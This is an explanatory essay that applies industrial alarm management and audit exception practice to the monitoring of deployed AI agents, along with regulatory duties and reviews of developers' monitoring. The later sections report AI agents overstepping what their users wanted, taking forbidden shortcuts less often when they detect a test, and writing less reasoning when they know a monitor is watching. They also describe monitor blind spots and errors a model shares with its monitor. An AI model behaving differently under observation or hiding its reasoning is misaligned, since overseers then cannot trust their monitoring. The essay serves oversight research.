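Refineries and chemical plants adopted a standard method for keeping alarms under control after serious accidents. At the Milford Haven refinery in Britain, operators abandoned their alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help" before an explosion in 1994. The International Society of Automation published the standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and a later edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, in 2016. Siemens, which sells control systems for plants, explains the standard in its guide. Its own auditors had struggled with alarm floods.

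The central principle is that every alarm requires a response. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, there should be no alarm. A plant begins by writing down its policy, including who is responsible for alarms and how many an operator can handle. Engineers then ask three questions about each proposed alarm:

- Does it indicate an abnormal condition?
- Does the operator have to act to prevent a specific consequence?
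- Does another alarm already indicate the same condition?

The invoice rule passes if a reviewer can still stop the payment or recover the money. A rule that lists weekend entries probably fails unless someone can say what a reviewer should do about an invoice entered on a Sunday. The company could still use weekend entry as one factor in a suspicion score.

Engineers record each approved alarm in a database, with its cause, its consequence, the recommended response and the time available to respond. Siemens describes plants where staff are afraid to remove an alarm because it was "obviously put there for a reason". If staff can look up the reason years later, they can remove the alarm when that reason no longer applies. Reviewers who inherit audit rules would benefit from the same information about each rule.

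An operator can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a set time and then restores it automatically. While hidden, the alarm stays on a list that anyone on duty can check. Siemens' auditors could switch off whole groups of controls in their pilot, and a time limit and a visible list would have made that much safer.

Changes to an alarm need review and approval. The plant also regularly compares the live settings with the database, which would reveal if someone had moved a limit from 10.0 to 99.99. Measurement continues throughout the alarm's life. A technical report from ISA (2022) distinguishes monitoring, which measures the alarm system's performance, from assessment, which compares the results with targets. An audit also examines work practices, such as how staff approve changes. U.S. Bank's falling alert counts would have looked good in monitoring, but auditors would have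 had to ask who approved the caps and why.

### Do the alarm rates suit audit work?

The standard suggests how many alarms one operating position can handle, measured over at least 30 days. The daily figures below come from the 2010 edition of Siemens' guide.

| Average alarms per operator | Very likely acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Per 10 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| Per hour | 6 | 12 |
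| Per day | 150 | 300 |

These rates are much too high for audit exceptions. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator has five minutes for each. If each exception takes 15 minutes to review, 150 a day would take 37.5 hours, a full day's work for nearly five people. The daily figures also assume a position staffed around the clock.

The standard counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood because an operator may overlook the one that needs immediate action. Auditors rarely face that danger, since a reviewer who receives ten exceptions at once can usually deal with them over the afternoon. For audit work, the age of the oldest unreviewed exception is a better warning sign than the number that arrive in ten minutes.

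Some of the other targets also suit audit. The ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than 5% of the total, and a plant that exceeds this can start its repairs with those ten. Few alarms should stay active for more than a day, although an audit department would need to allow longer. The most useful target for audit is zero unauthorised suppressions or changes to settings, which a company can meet however many exceptions it has.

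A company should set its own rate by dividing its reviewers' available hours by the time a proper review takes. Using that rate to limit what the system may flag would create a cap like U.S. Bank's. When exceptions exceed the rate, the company should look for causes it can remove and, if that isn't enough, hire reviewers or openly accept the risk.

### When the flood is accurate

Reducing the number of exceptions can do harm if most of them are real violations. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices above $50,000 in a quarter, and 300 lack the second approval that its policy requires. Reviewers find that 294 of the 300 were for genuine purchases at fair prices. Managers call these false positives and raise the monitoring rule's limit to $100,000, which leaves 40 exceptions.

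The chart of exceptions now shows an 87% improvement, but managers may be skipping the approval as often as before. All 300 exceptions were true positives because the control failed each time, whether or not the company lost money. The company didn't need the control when the prices were fair, but it did need it for the six other payments.

Before changing a rule, the company should find out why a sample of records broke it. If the usual reason is bad data or a badly written condition, it should fix the rule. If staff routinely override the control, it has to address the control itself, and could do so by setting up the accounting system to block payment until a second manager approves. Klein Tank and van Hillo favour such automatic prevention over finding faults afterwards. Blocking would end these exceptions, although buyers might respond by splitting their invoices.

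The company might instead decide that a $50,000 limit is too strict and raise it in the policy. That is reasonable if the person who decides has the authority to accept the risk. An analyst who changes only the monitoring rule makes the same decision without that authority, and leaves a policy that nobody follows or checks.

One practitioner interviewed by Best and colleagues argued that the more often a control fails, the less auditors can rely on it and the less reason they have to keep testing it. In this example, 300 failures already show that the control doesn't work. Auditors would learn more by looking for the losses it should have prevented.

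### A record for every exception

A good disposition record lets another person see what the reviewer decided and check the reasons. For the manager who paid a $62,000 invoice without a second approval, it might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The accounts payable manager, by name |
| Deadline | 14 days after the flag |
| Reason code | Control not followed, no loss found |
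| Evidence | Purchase order, delivery note, written answer from the manager who paid |
| Action | Finance director reviews the purchase; IT blocks single approval |
| Feedback to the rule | None, as the rule worked correctly |

The owner should be one person rather than a shared mailbox, where everyone can assume that somebody else will act. The IIA asks for a named owner and a planned completion date for every action plan, and for later monitoring to check that the repair worked. If invoices with only one approval keep appearing, the exception should not count as resolved, even if IT has reported the work complete.

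Some practitioners in Best and colleagues' study sent exceptions to the IT service desk as tickets. Ticketing systems already record who has a task and how long it has been open, so a company can use one without building anything new. When a deadline passes, the ticket should go to someone who can release staff or stop payments. A reminder to the original owner is unlikely to help if that person has too much work.

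Recording a reason code for each closed exception helps identify what needs fixing. A useful list of codes separates bad data, a badly written rule, authorised conduct, a control that staff did not follow, an honest error and suspected fraud. For example, fifty closures for bad data should go to whoever runs the data feed, while fifty for authorised conduct may justify a narrow exemption.

The list also needs a code for exceptions closed without investigation. If reviewers have to choose between "fault" and "no fault", they will usually mark exceptions they had no time to read as "no fault", which distorts the rule's recorded precision.

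Reviewers also need to leave enough evidence for the next person. At the Texas City refinery, the operator who came on shift before an explosion that killed 15 people had only a three-line logbook entry to work from. One of Siemens' control systems can require a comment before an operator acknowledges an alarm, and it doesn't let anyone overwrite earlier comments. The same restriction in audit software would stop a reviewer from rewriting an explanation after someone questions it.

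A second reviewer should recheck a random sample of closed exceptions without seeing the first decision. Suppose the second reviewer disagrees with 3 of 60 closures. The best estimate is that 5% of all closures are wrong, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or about 10 to 140 mistakes per 1,000 closures. Nobody can investigate 50 exceptions in the same minute, so some closures that share a timestamp would also be worth checking.

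### A backlog that grows by 10%

Even a small shortage of reviewers soon makes deadlines impossible to meet. Suppose reviewers close 1,000 exceptions a month and 1,100 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 a month, which is only 25 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If reviewers take the oldest exceptions first, the wait for a new one grows as follows:

| Months | Backlog | Wait before review |
|---:|---:|---:|
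| 6 | 600 | 18 days |
| 12 | 1,200 | 36 days |
| 24 | 2,400 | 73 days |

With a 30-day deadline, no exception is late until around the tenth month, when the wait passes 30 days. From then on, every exception is late. A manager who watches only the share closed on time sees no problem until that point, but could see it coming in the first month by comparing arrivals with closures.

Reviewers could meet the deadline for most exceptions by taking the newest first, but about 100 a month would never be reviewed. They could also close the backlog in bulk, which would bring the wait back to zero and hide the shortage for another ten months.

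Hiring 10% more reviewers at the end of the first year would stop the queue from growing but leave 1,200 exceptions in it. To clear them within six months, the team would have to close 1,300 a month, 30% more than before. Removing a cause may be cheaper. If one wrong supplier record produces 200 of the 1,100 monthly exceptions, correcting it cuts new exceptions to 900 a month. It also resolves about 220 of those already waiting, and the existing staff can clear the rest in about ten months.

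### Flagged items in financial audits

External auditors face the same problem when they use software to test every transaction in an account. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addressed it in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), noting that such a test may return dozens or hundreds of items. Existing standards explained how to evaluate a sample but not what to do with items flagged in a test of the whole population.

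Under the amended standard, investigating flagged items is part of the auditor's response to the risk of misstatement. The auditor should determine whether the items, individually or together, indicate a misstatement in the accounts or a weakness in the company's controls. The question about controls matters when there are many correctly flagged items. An auditor who finds that 294 unapproved payments were for genuine purchases still has to consider what the missing approvals indicate about the control.

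Under existing standards, asking managers for an explanation does not provide sufficient evidence on its own. An auditor who selected only certain items to test should also consider whether the rest of the account could contain a material misstatement, and do more testing if there is a reasonable possibility of one.

The Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' group, asked in its comments (CAQ, 2023) for guidance on investigating items when auditors test 100% of a population. Several commenters asked whether auditors could check a sample of the flagged items or had to check them all. The PCAOB declined to prescribe an answer, saying that circumstances vary too much. Auditors can choose how to investigate, as long as the evidence as a whole is sufficient for the purpose of the test.

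The PCAOB allows auditors to group items and test them together in some cases. One example it gives is differences between invoices and payments that all result from exchange rates, where the customers' contracts allow for them and the company has accounted for them correctly. Grouping may be inappropriate if the items are unrelated. On this reasoning, an auditor could treat the 388 invoices with the $1.80 difference as one group after confirming the contract price, but would need to look at the other 12 separately.

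A test that flags no exceptions isn't conclusive either. For example, software that matches every quantity invoiced to a quantity shipped is comparing two figures from the company's own records. The PCAOB suggests that auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts.

Auditors do sometimes fail to follow up on flagged items. The PCAOB reports that its oversight found auditors violating existing standards when they evaluated certain items that such software had identified. This finding doesn't establish how common the problem is, or how often auditors explained items away in bulk. U.S. Bank's neglected wire report is a more detailed example, although it concerns the bank's own monitoring and not an external audit.

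The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB. For calendar-year companies, the first audits under the new wording therefore cover 2026, and auditors will finish most of them in early 2027.

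## False alarms in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

Organisations monitor deployed AI systems much as they monitor payments, using software that checks inputs and outputs and flags whatever looks wrong. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring should catch mistakes and unauthorised actions and strategies, but many of the techniques are new and researchers understand their limits poorly. False alarms are a problem in statistical checks on a model's data, classifiers that read conversations or agents' actions, and prompts that ask a person to approve an action.

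### Statistical checks on a model's data

A model that scores loan applications is trained on data from past applicants. If new applicants differ from them, for example because incomes have risen, the scores may become unreliable. Engineers use the term "drift" for this change in applicants. A drift detector compares recent values of each feature (an input such as income or age) with a reference set and raises an alarm if chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

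Suppose a company tests 200 features every hour, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate. When nothing has changed, the 4,800 tests each day raise 48 alarms. If the features are independent, 87% of hours have at least one alarm. At 15 minutes each, the alarms take 12 hours of work a day.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in an hour at 1%, the company tests each feature at 0.005%. It then gets about one false alarm every four days.

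The stricter test also misses more real changes. Suppose the model receives 1,000 records an hour, each hour's records are independent of the last, and the average of one feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table compares both settings with a third rule, which keeps the 1% test but requires two alarms in a row on the same feature.

| Rule | False alarms per day | Chance of catching a one-hour change | Average time to detect a lasting change |
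|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% test | 48 | 72% | 1.4 hours |
| 1% test, two alarms in a row | 0.48 | about 1% | 3.3 hours |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.24 | 19% | 5.4 hours |

If the change lasts, the correction delays the alarm by about four hours, which hardly matters for a loan model. Waiting for two alarms is faster than using the correction and adds few false alarms, but it misses almost every change that lasts only an hour.

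Another correction limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the 200 results from least to most likely to be due to chance and applies a looser threshold to each successive result. The threshold is still 0.005% for the first result but rises to 0.2% by the fortieth. This helps when a broken data feed alters 40 features at once. When only one feature has changed, the correction is about as strict as Bonferroni's.

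Neither correction is designed to remove alarms about changes that are real but too small to matter. With a million records an hour and a standard deviation of $40,000 in incomes, the 1% test would flag a $120 rise in average income about two times in three. The alarm would be correct, like the one about the burst pipe, but nobody would need to act on it.

Some detectors therefore measure how large a change is. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up how far the share in each bin has moved. By convention, a result above 0.2 counts as drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this index and four other detectors over 30 simulated days. Each day's records came from the same public data set as the reference, so nothing had drifted. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100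 records it raised one on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. If ten bins share 50 records, each holds about five, so a difference of two or three records looks like a large change.

A detector can also raise few false alarms because it detects very little. In Singh's tests, maximum mean discrepancy, a method that compares all the features together, raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the changes of 5 to 20 years that Singh made to the age feature. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, raised similarly few false alarms and caught the largest changes on up to 90% of days.

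Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without it. The counts without the correction are also too low. Testing 14 independent features daily at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged fewer than 0.5. The software may have applied a correction in both versions. The stability index results do not depend on the correction, so they are the more useful part of the paper.

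### What engineers do with the alarms

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed engineers who keep models running at companies. When discussing data errors, the engineers complained most about false-positive alerts, which went off even though the model was performing adequately. Many had put alerts on every input and output column. One said that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and remembered only one critical alert in years. Some teams silenced alerts, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance.

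None of the engineers had found settings that worked. One said that companies had the software to raise alerts but "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds. Another described a tool that recorded which alerts the engineer on duty had acted on and used this history to reduce noise. Sophos later used its analysts' decisions in a similar way.

The engineers worried little about gradual drift, because frequent retraining dealt with it. Missing and corrupted data caused them more trouble. A team that retrains its model every day may therefore benefit more from a few strict data quality checks than from hourly drift tests on every feature.

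A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that on-duty engineers investigate only a fraction of their data-quality alerts. It repeats some of the quotations, so it is not independent confirmation. But a November 2026 literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describes the same sequence, in which poorly calibrated detectors raise many drift alarms, engineers stop trusting them, and some teams ignore the monitors or turn them off.

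Few people have measured whether the available tools do any better. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of companies that sell the tools. The review also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the configuration and investigation. Alerts can therefore arrive faster than people can investigate them.

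### Classifiers that read conversations and actions

Language models produce text, and agents built on them also take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Developers often monitor both with a second model, which reads each conversation or action and decides whether to flag it.

OpenAI monitors its own employees' coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of records of the agents' work in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and none triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, or at most one for every 20,000 records. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. A small team can properly investigate seven conversations a day, so OpenAI's moderate alerts show no sign of overload.

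A short queue can also mean that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI compared the alerts with incidents that employees had reported separately, and found that the monitor had flagged every one. U.S. Bank neglected to make this kind of comparison with referrals and tips. The result is stronger evidence if there were many reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of flagging them all.

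Anthropic has published error rates for a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they happen. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, but in "auto mode" the classifier makes most of these decisions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same evidence before deciding.

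The company tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also increased the share of dangerous actions let through, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

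The table shows the daily queue, assuming a person spends two minutes on each flag. The first two rows count only false positives. The third row uses the upper limit of OpenAI's rate, which covers whole work records instead of single actions.

| Monitor | Rate | Flags per 100,000 checks | Hours of review | Flags per million checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% | 8,500 | 283 | 85,000 |
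| Auto mode, both stages | 0.4% | 400 | 13 | 4,000 |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | 0.005% | 5 | 0.2 | 50 |

Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the two stages would catch about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block 400 others, for a precision of 2%. The false-positive rate is five times lower than in the earlier example of a million records, but the base rate is ten times lower, so precision is below the 4.3% in that example.

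Anthropic avoids most of this queue by telling the agent why its action was blocked and instructing it to find a safer way. A person becomes involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false positive usually requires only one retry. This would not work for an invoice, because a manager who has skipped an approval cannot simply try again until the rule is satisfied. However, nobody has to record whether a block was right, so ordinary use does not produce the dispositions needed to calculate precision.

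Counts of blocks alone are easy to misread. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. The classifier may well have stopped dangerous actions at Gusto, but it could have produced the same figure without stopping any.

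The false-positive rate also depends on what users ask for. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich used 128 scenarios, varying how specific the request was and how much damage an action could do. The tasks included deleting old branches of a code project and cancelling jobs. Auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%, about 50 times the rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Per 100,000 acceptable actions, that is 19,800 false blocks, compared with about 400 at the ordinary rate. Ordinary work contains far fewer borderline requests, but a company that gives its agents vague instructions should expect more than 400.

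Precision for serious harm was low in another of Anthropic's data sets. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of the other flagged sessions may have contained lesser harm that deserved a review.

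### Prompts that ask for approval

An approval prompt is in effect a monitoring rule that flags every action of a certain kind for a person to review. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%.

If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

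Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, which the audit experiments described earlier were too short to detect. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were also working on somebody else's code, and may have been less careful than they would be with their own. Even so, a prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven is a weak control, and it would still be weak if it stopped twice as many.

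Many users have switched off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts disabled. Siemens's auditors similarly switched off whole groups of controls.

People do push back when a request is worth their time. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often and explain what the agent intends to do. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detected danger. Still, the difference suggests that a company should ask people for a few decisions, with enough context to judge them, and leave routine commands to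 software.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Someone who reads every command carefully may well catch more than the classifier does, but the experiment shows that people seldom read that carefully.

### Outputs without an agreed correct answer

An auditor can establish whether a second manager approved an invoice, but it is often harder to tell whether an agent did something wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, the company thinks that a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not cover overwriting the project's history, but reasonable reviewers could disagree.

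Labeling errors matter more when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, and reviewers mislabel 2% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. They would correctly label 98 actions as dangerous but also give that label to 1,998 harmless ones. A perfect monitor, which flags only the 100 dangerous actions, would appear to catch just 98 of 2,096, a recall of less than 5%. Loosening the monitor to match the labels would fill the review queue with harmless actions.

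A second reviewer can recheck the cases where the monitor and the labels differ, which takes much less work than relabelling everything. Rechecking will not settle cases where the policy is unclear. One company in Shankar and colleagues' interviews used junior analysts to label data, found that their labels often conflicted, and did not know how to reconcile them.

Even when a prediction has a correct answer, that answer may arrive late. An engineer in the same study waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions were right, and sometimes never found out. Drift alarms are attractive partly because they don't need correct answers, but without them they can't show whether the model's performance has suffered.

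### Systems that change every few weeks

Companies rarely replace their accounting software and can prepare for the change, whereas the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained their models at intervals from an hour to a few months. None of these engineers had a scientific method for choosing the interval. Each new version of a model can make the monitoring baseline out of date, as in the earlier example of 500 network devices.

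Tests of the monitors go out of date too. In its article of August 7, 2026, Anthropic compared its safeguards with OpenAI's, using the versions available on July 17. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication, which could change the results.

An organisation that buys its model from a developer may not control when the model changes. In the earlier example, showing that an automatic reviewer misses fewer than 5% of true exceptions took 300 hours. If the model changed every two months and the organisation repeated the test each time, it would spend 1,800 hours a year, about one person's full-time work. Testing a smaller sample after each minor update and running the full test after each major one would be more realistic, though the organisation would know less about its monitor between full tests.

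### Reviewers that share the model's errors

AI monitoring often lacks the separation of duties that financial controls depend on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer.

If an agent's own safety check and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the monitor catches nothing that the agent's check missed. A third model of the same kind might only add false positives.

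The test with 128 scenarios shows how little separation there can be between an agent and the models that check it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic also named as its classifier, and another Claude model labelled the results, with people verifying them. If the agent, classifier and labeller all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, only the human check could reveal it.

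Anthropic tries to make its classifier more independent by withholding the agent's explanations, which could lead it to label a dangerous command as safe. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. In the company's tests, it was worse at detecting overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Withholding this information doesn't remove any blind spots the two models share.

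Errors can overlap even when the second reviewer is human. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to stop about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. To learn how much a second check adds, an organisation should therefore measure how many of the first check's misses it catches, rather than its overall detection rate.

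### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may act differently as a result. Existing invoices don't change when an auditor examines them. The people who write invoices may behave better during an audit, but they can't change last month's records to suit it.

AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites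 a figure from Anthropic of about 29% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The two numbers come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

A model does nothing wrong by considering that it might be in a test, and a rule that flagged this would have flagged nearly every run. The important question is whether the model then behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative, and it covers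 only one task.

If the difference holds more widely, it affects staffing as well as safety. A company might run 10,000 trial tasks before introducing an agent, find 700 violations and hire enough reviewers for that rate. If the agent then behaved in ordinary use as Fable 5.2 did without the extra line, 10,000 tasks would contain 3,400 violations, nearly five times as many. The company would immediately have too few reviewers, and its managers might blame the monitor for raising false alarms.

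Models may also leave reviewers less to read. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. Some models need less written reasoning anyway. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. A reviewer who sees only the action and none of the reasoning has as little to go on as an auditor who sees only two fields from an invoice.

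AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. To estimate how often a monitor is wrong, an organisation can rely less on staged tests and more on a random sample of ordinary sessions, chosen after the work is finished, because these give the model no artificial scenario to recognise. As with unflagged invoices, the sample must be large when violations are rare. If 1 session in 1,000 contains a violation, reviewers need to read about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

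## What continuous assurance of AI would have to report

The EU's AI Act, the main US framework, the international management standard and the White House accord of September 2026 all call for companies to monitor AI systems after deployment and correct the problems they find. None of them requires a company to report how many exceptions its monitoring raises or how many of those anyone reads.

### What the rules require

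The AI Act's monitoring duties fall mainly on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 72 requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. Monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the provider decides what to count and where to set thresholds.

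Article 73 is more precise about follow-up. A provider must tell the authorities about a serious incident, which includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once it becomes aware of the incident, the provider generally has 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. A provider that leaves its exceptions unread may not become aware of an incident for months, so a backlog can postpone the duty to report. A regulator could reply that the provider broke Article 72 by failing to analyse its data, but would first have to learn about the backlog.

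Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

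The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in production, plan for user feedback, incident response and changes to the system, and evaluate whether their own measurements are effective. A company that followed this guidance would test its monitor, but the framework sets no figure for alerts, thresholds or reviews.

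ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside bodies can certify that companies meet it. It requires companies to decide what to monitor, how, and when to analyse the results, then to audit themselves and correct any failure to meet the standard. An annex covers monitoring in operation, event logs and telling users about incidents. Since each company picks its own measures, the standard does not rule out choosing the percentage of checks that are running as a measure, though a good certifier would question that choice.

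The White House accord comes closest to continuous assurance. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the "super intelligence" in its name means AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor models in training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The internal team and the committee must also make sure someone fixes the problems they identify.

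The companies later agreed on dates, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

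If "operate as intended" means only that the software runs, a company can comply even if nobody reads the output. The January standards could define the phrase more strictly.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders have already tried to judge one signatory's monitoring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report claiming that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI models.

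An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. It covers automated checks that run after the event, tests of those checks, safeguards that block actions, and the monitoring system's limitations. The report's reviewers, who call their review relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could read the company's account of its monitoring but had no underlying records to compare it with.

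Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version were likely to overrate the monitoring and could not tell by how much.

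Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and the reviewers write that they changed no conclusions before publication. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a company with a veto can also block the publication of an unfavourable review.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic's summary of a small staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). Recording an unread exception as harmless is the same mistake in a monitoring system.

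METR has since gained much more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as its own risk assessors do, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to its headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

More access also meant more confidential information to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review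 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, used the same terms. Neither document is mainly about monitoring, but the arrangement would suit monitoring figures well.

### Seven figures and the failures behind them

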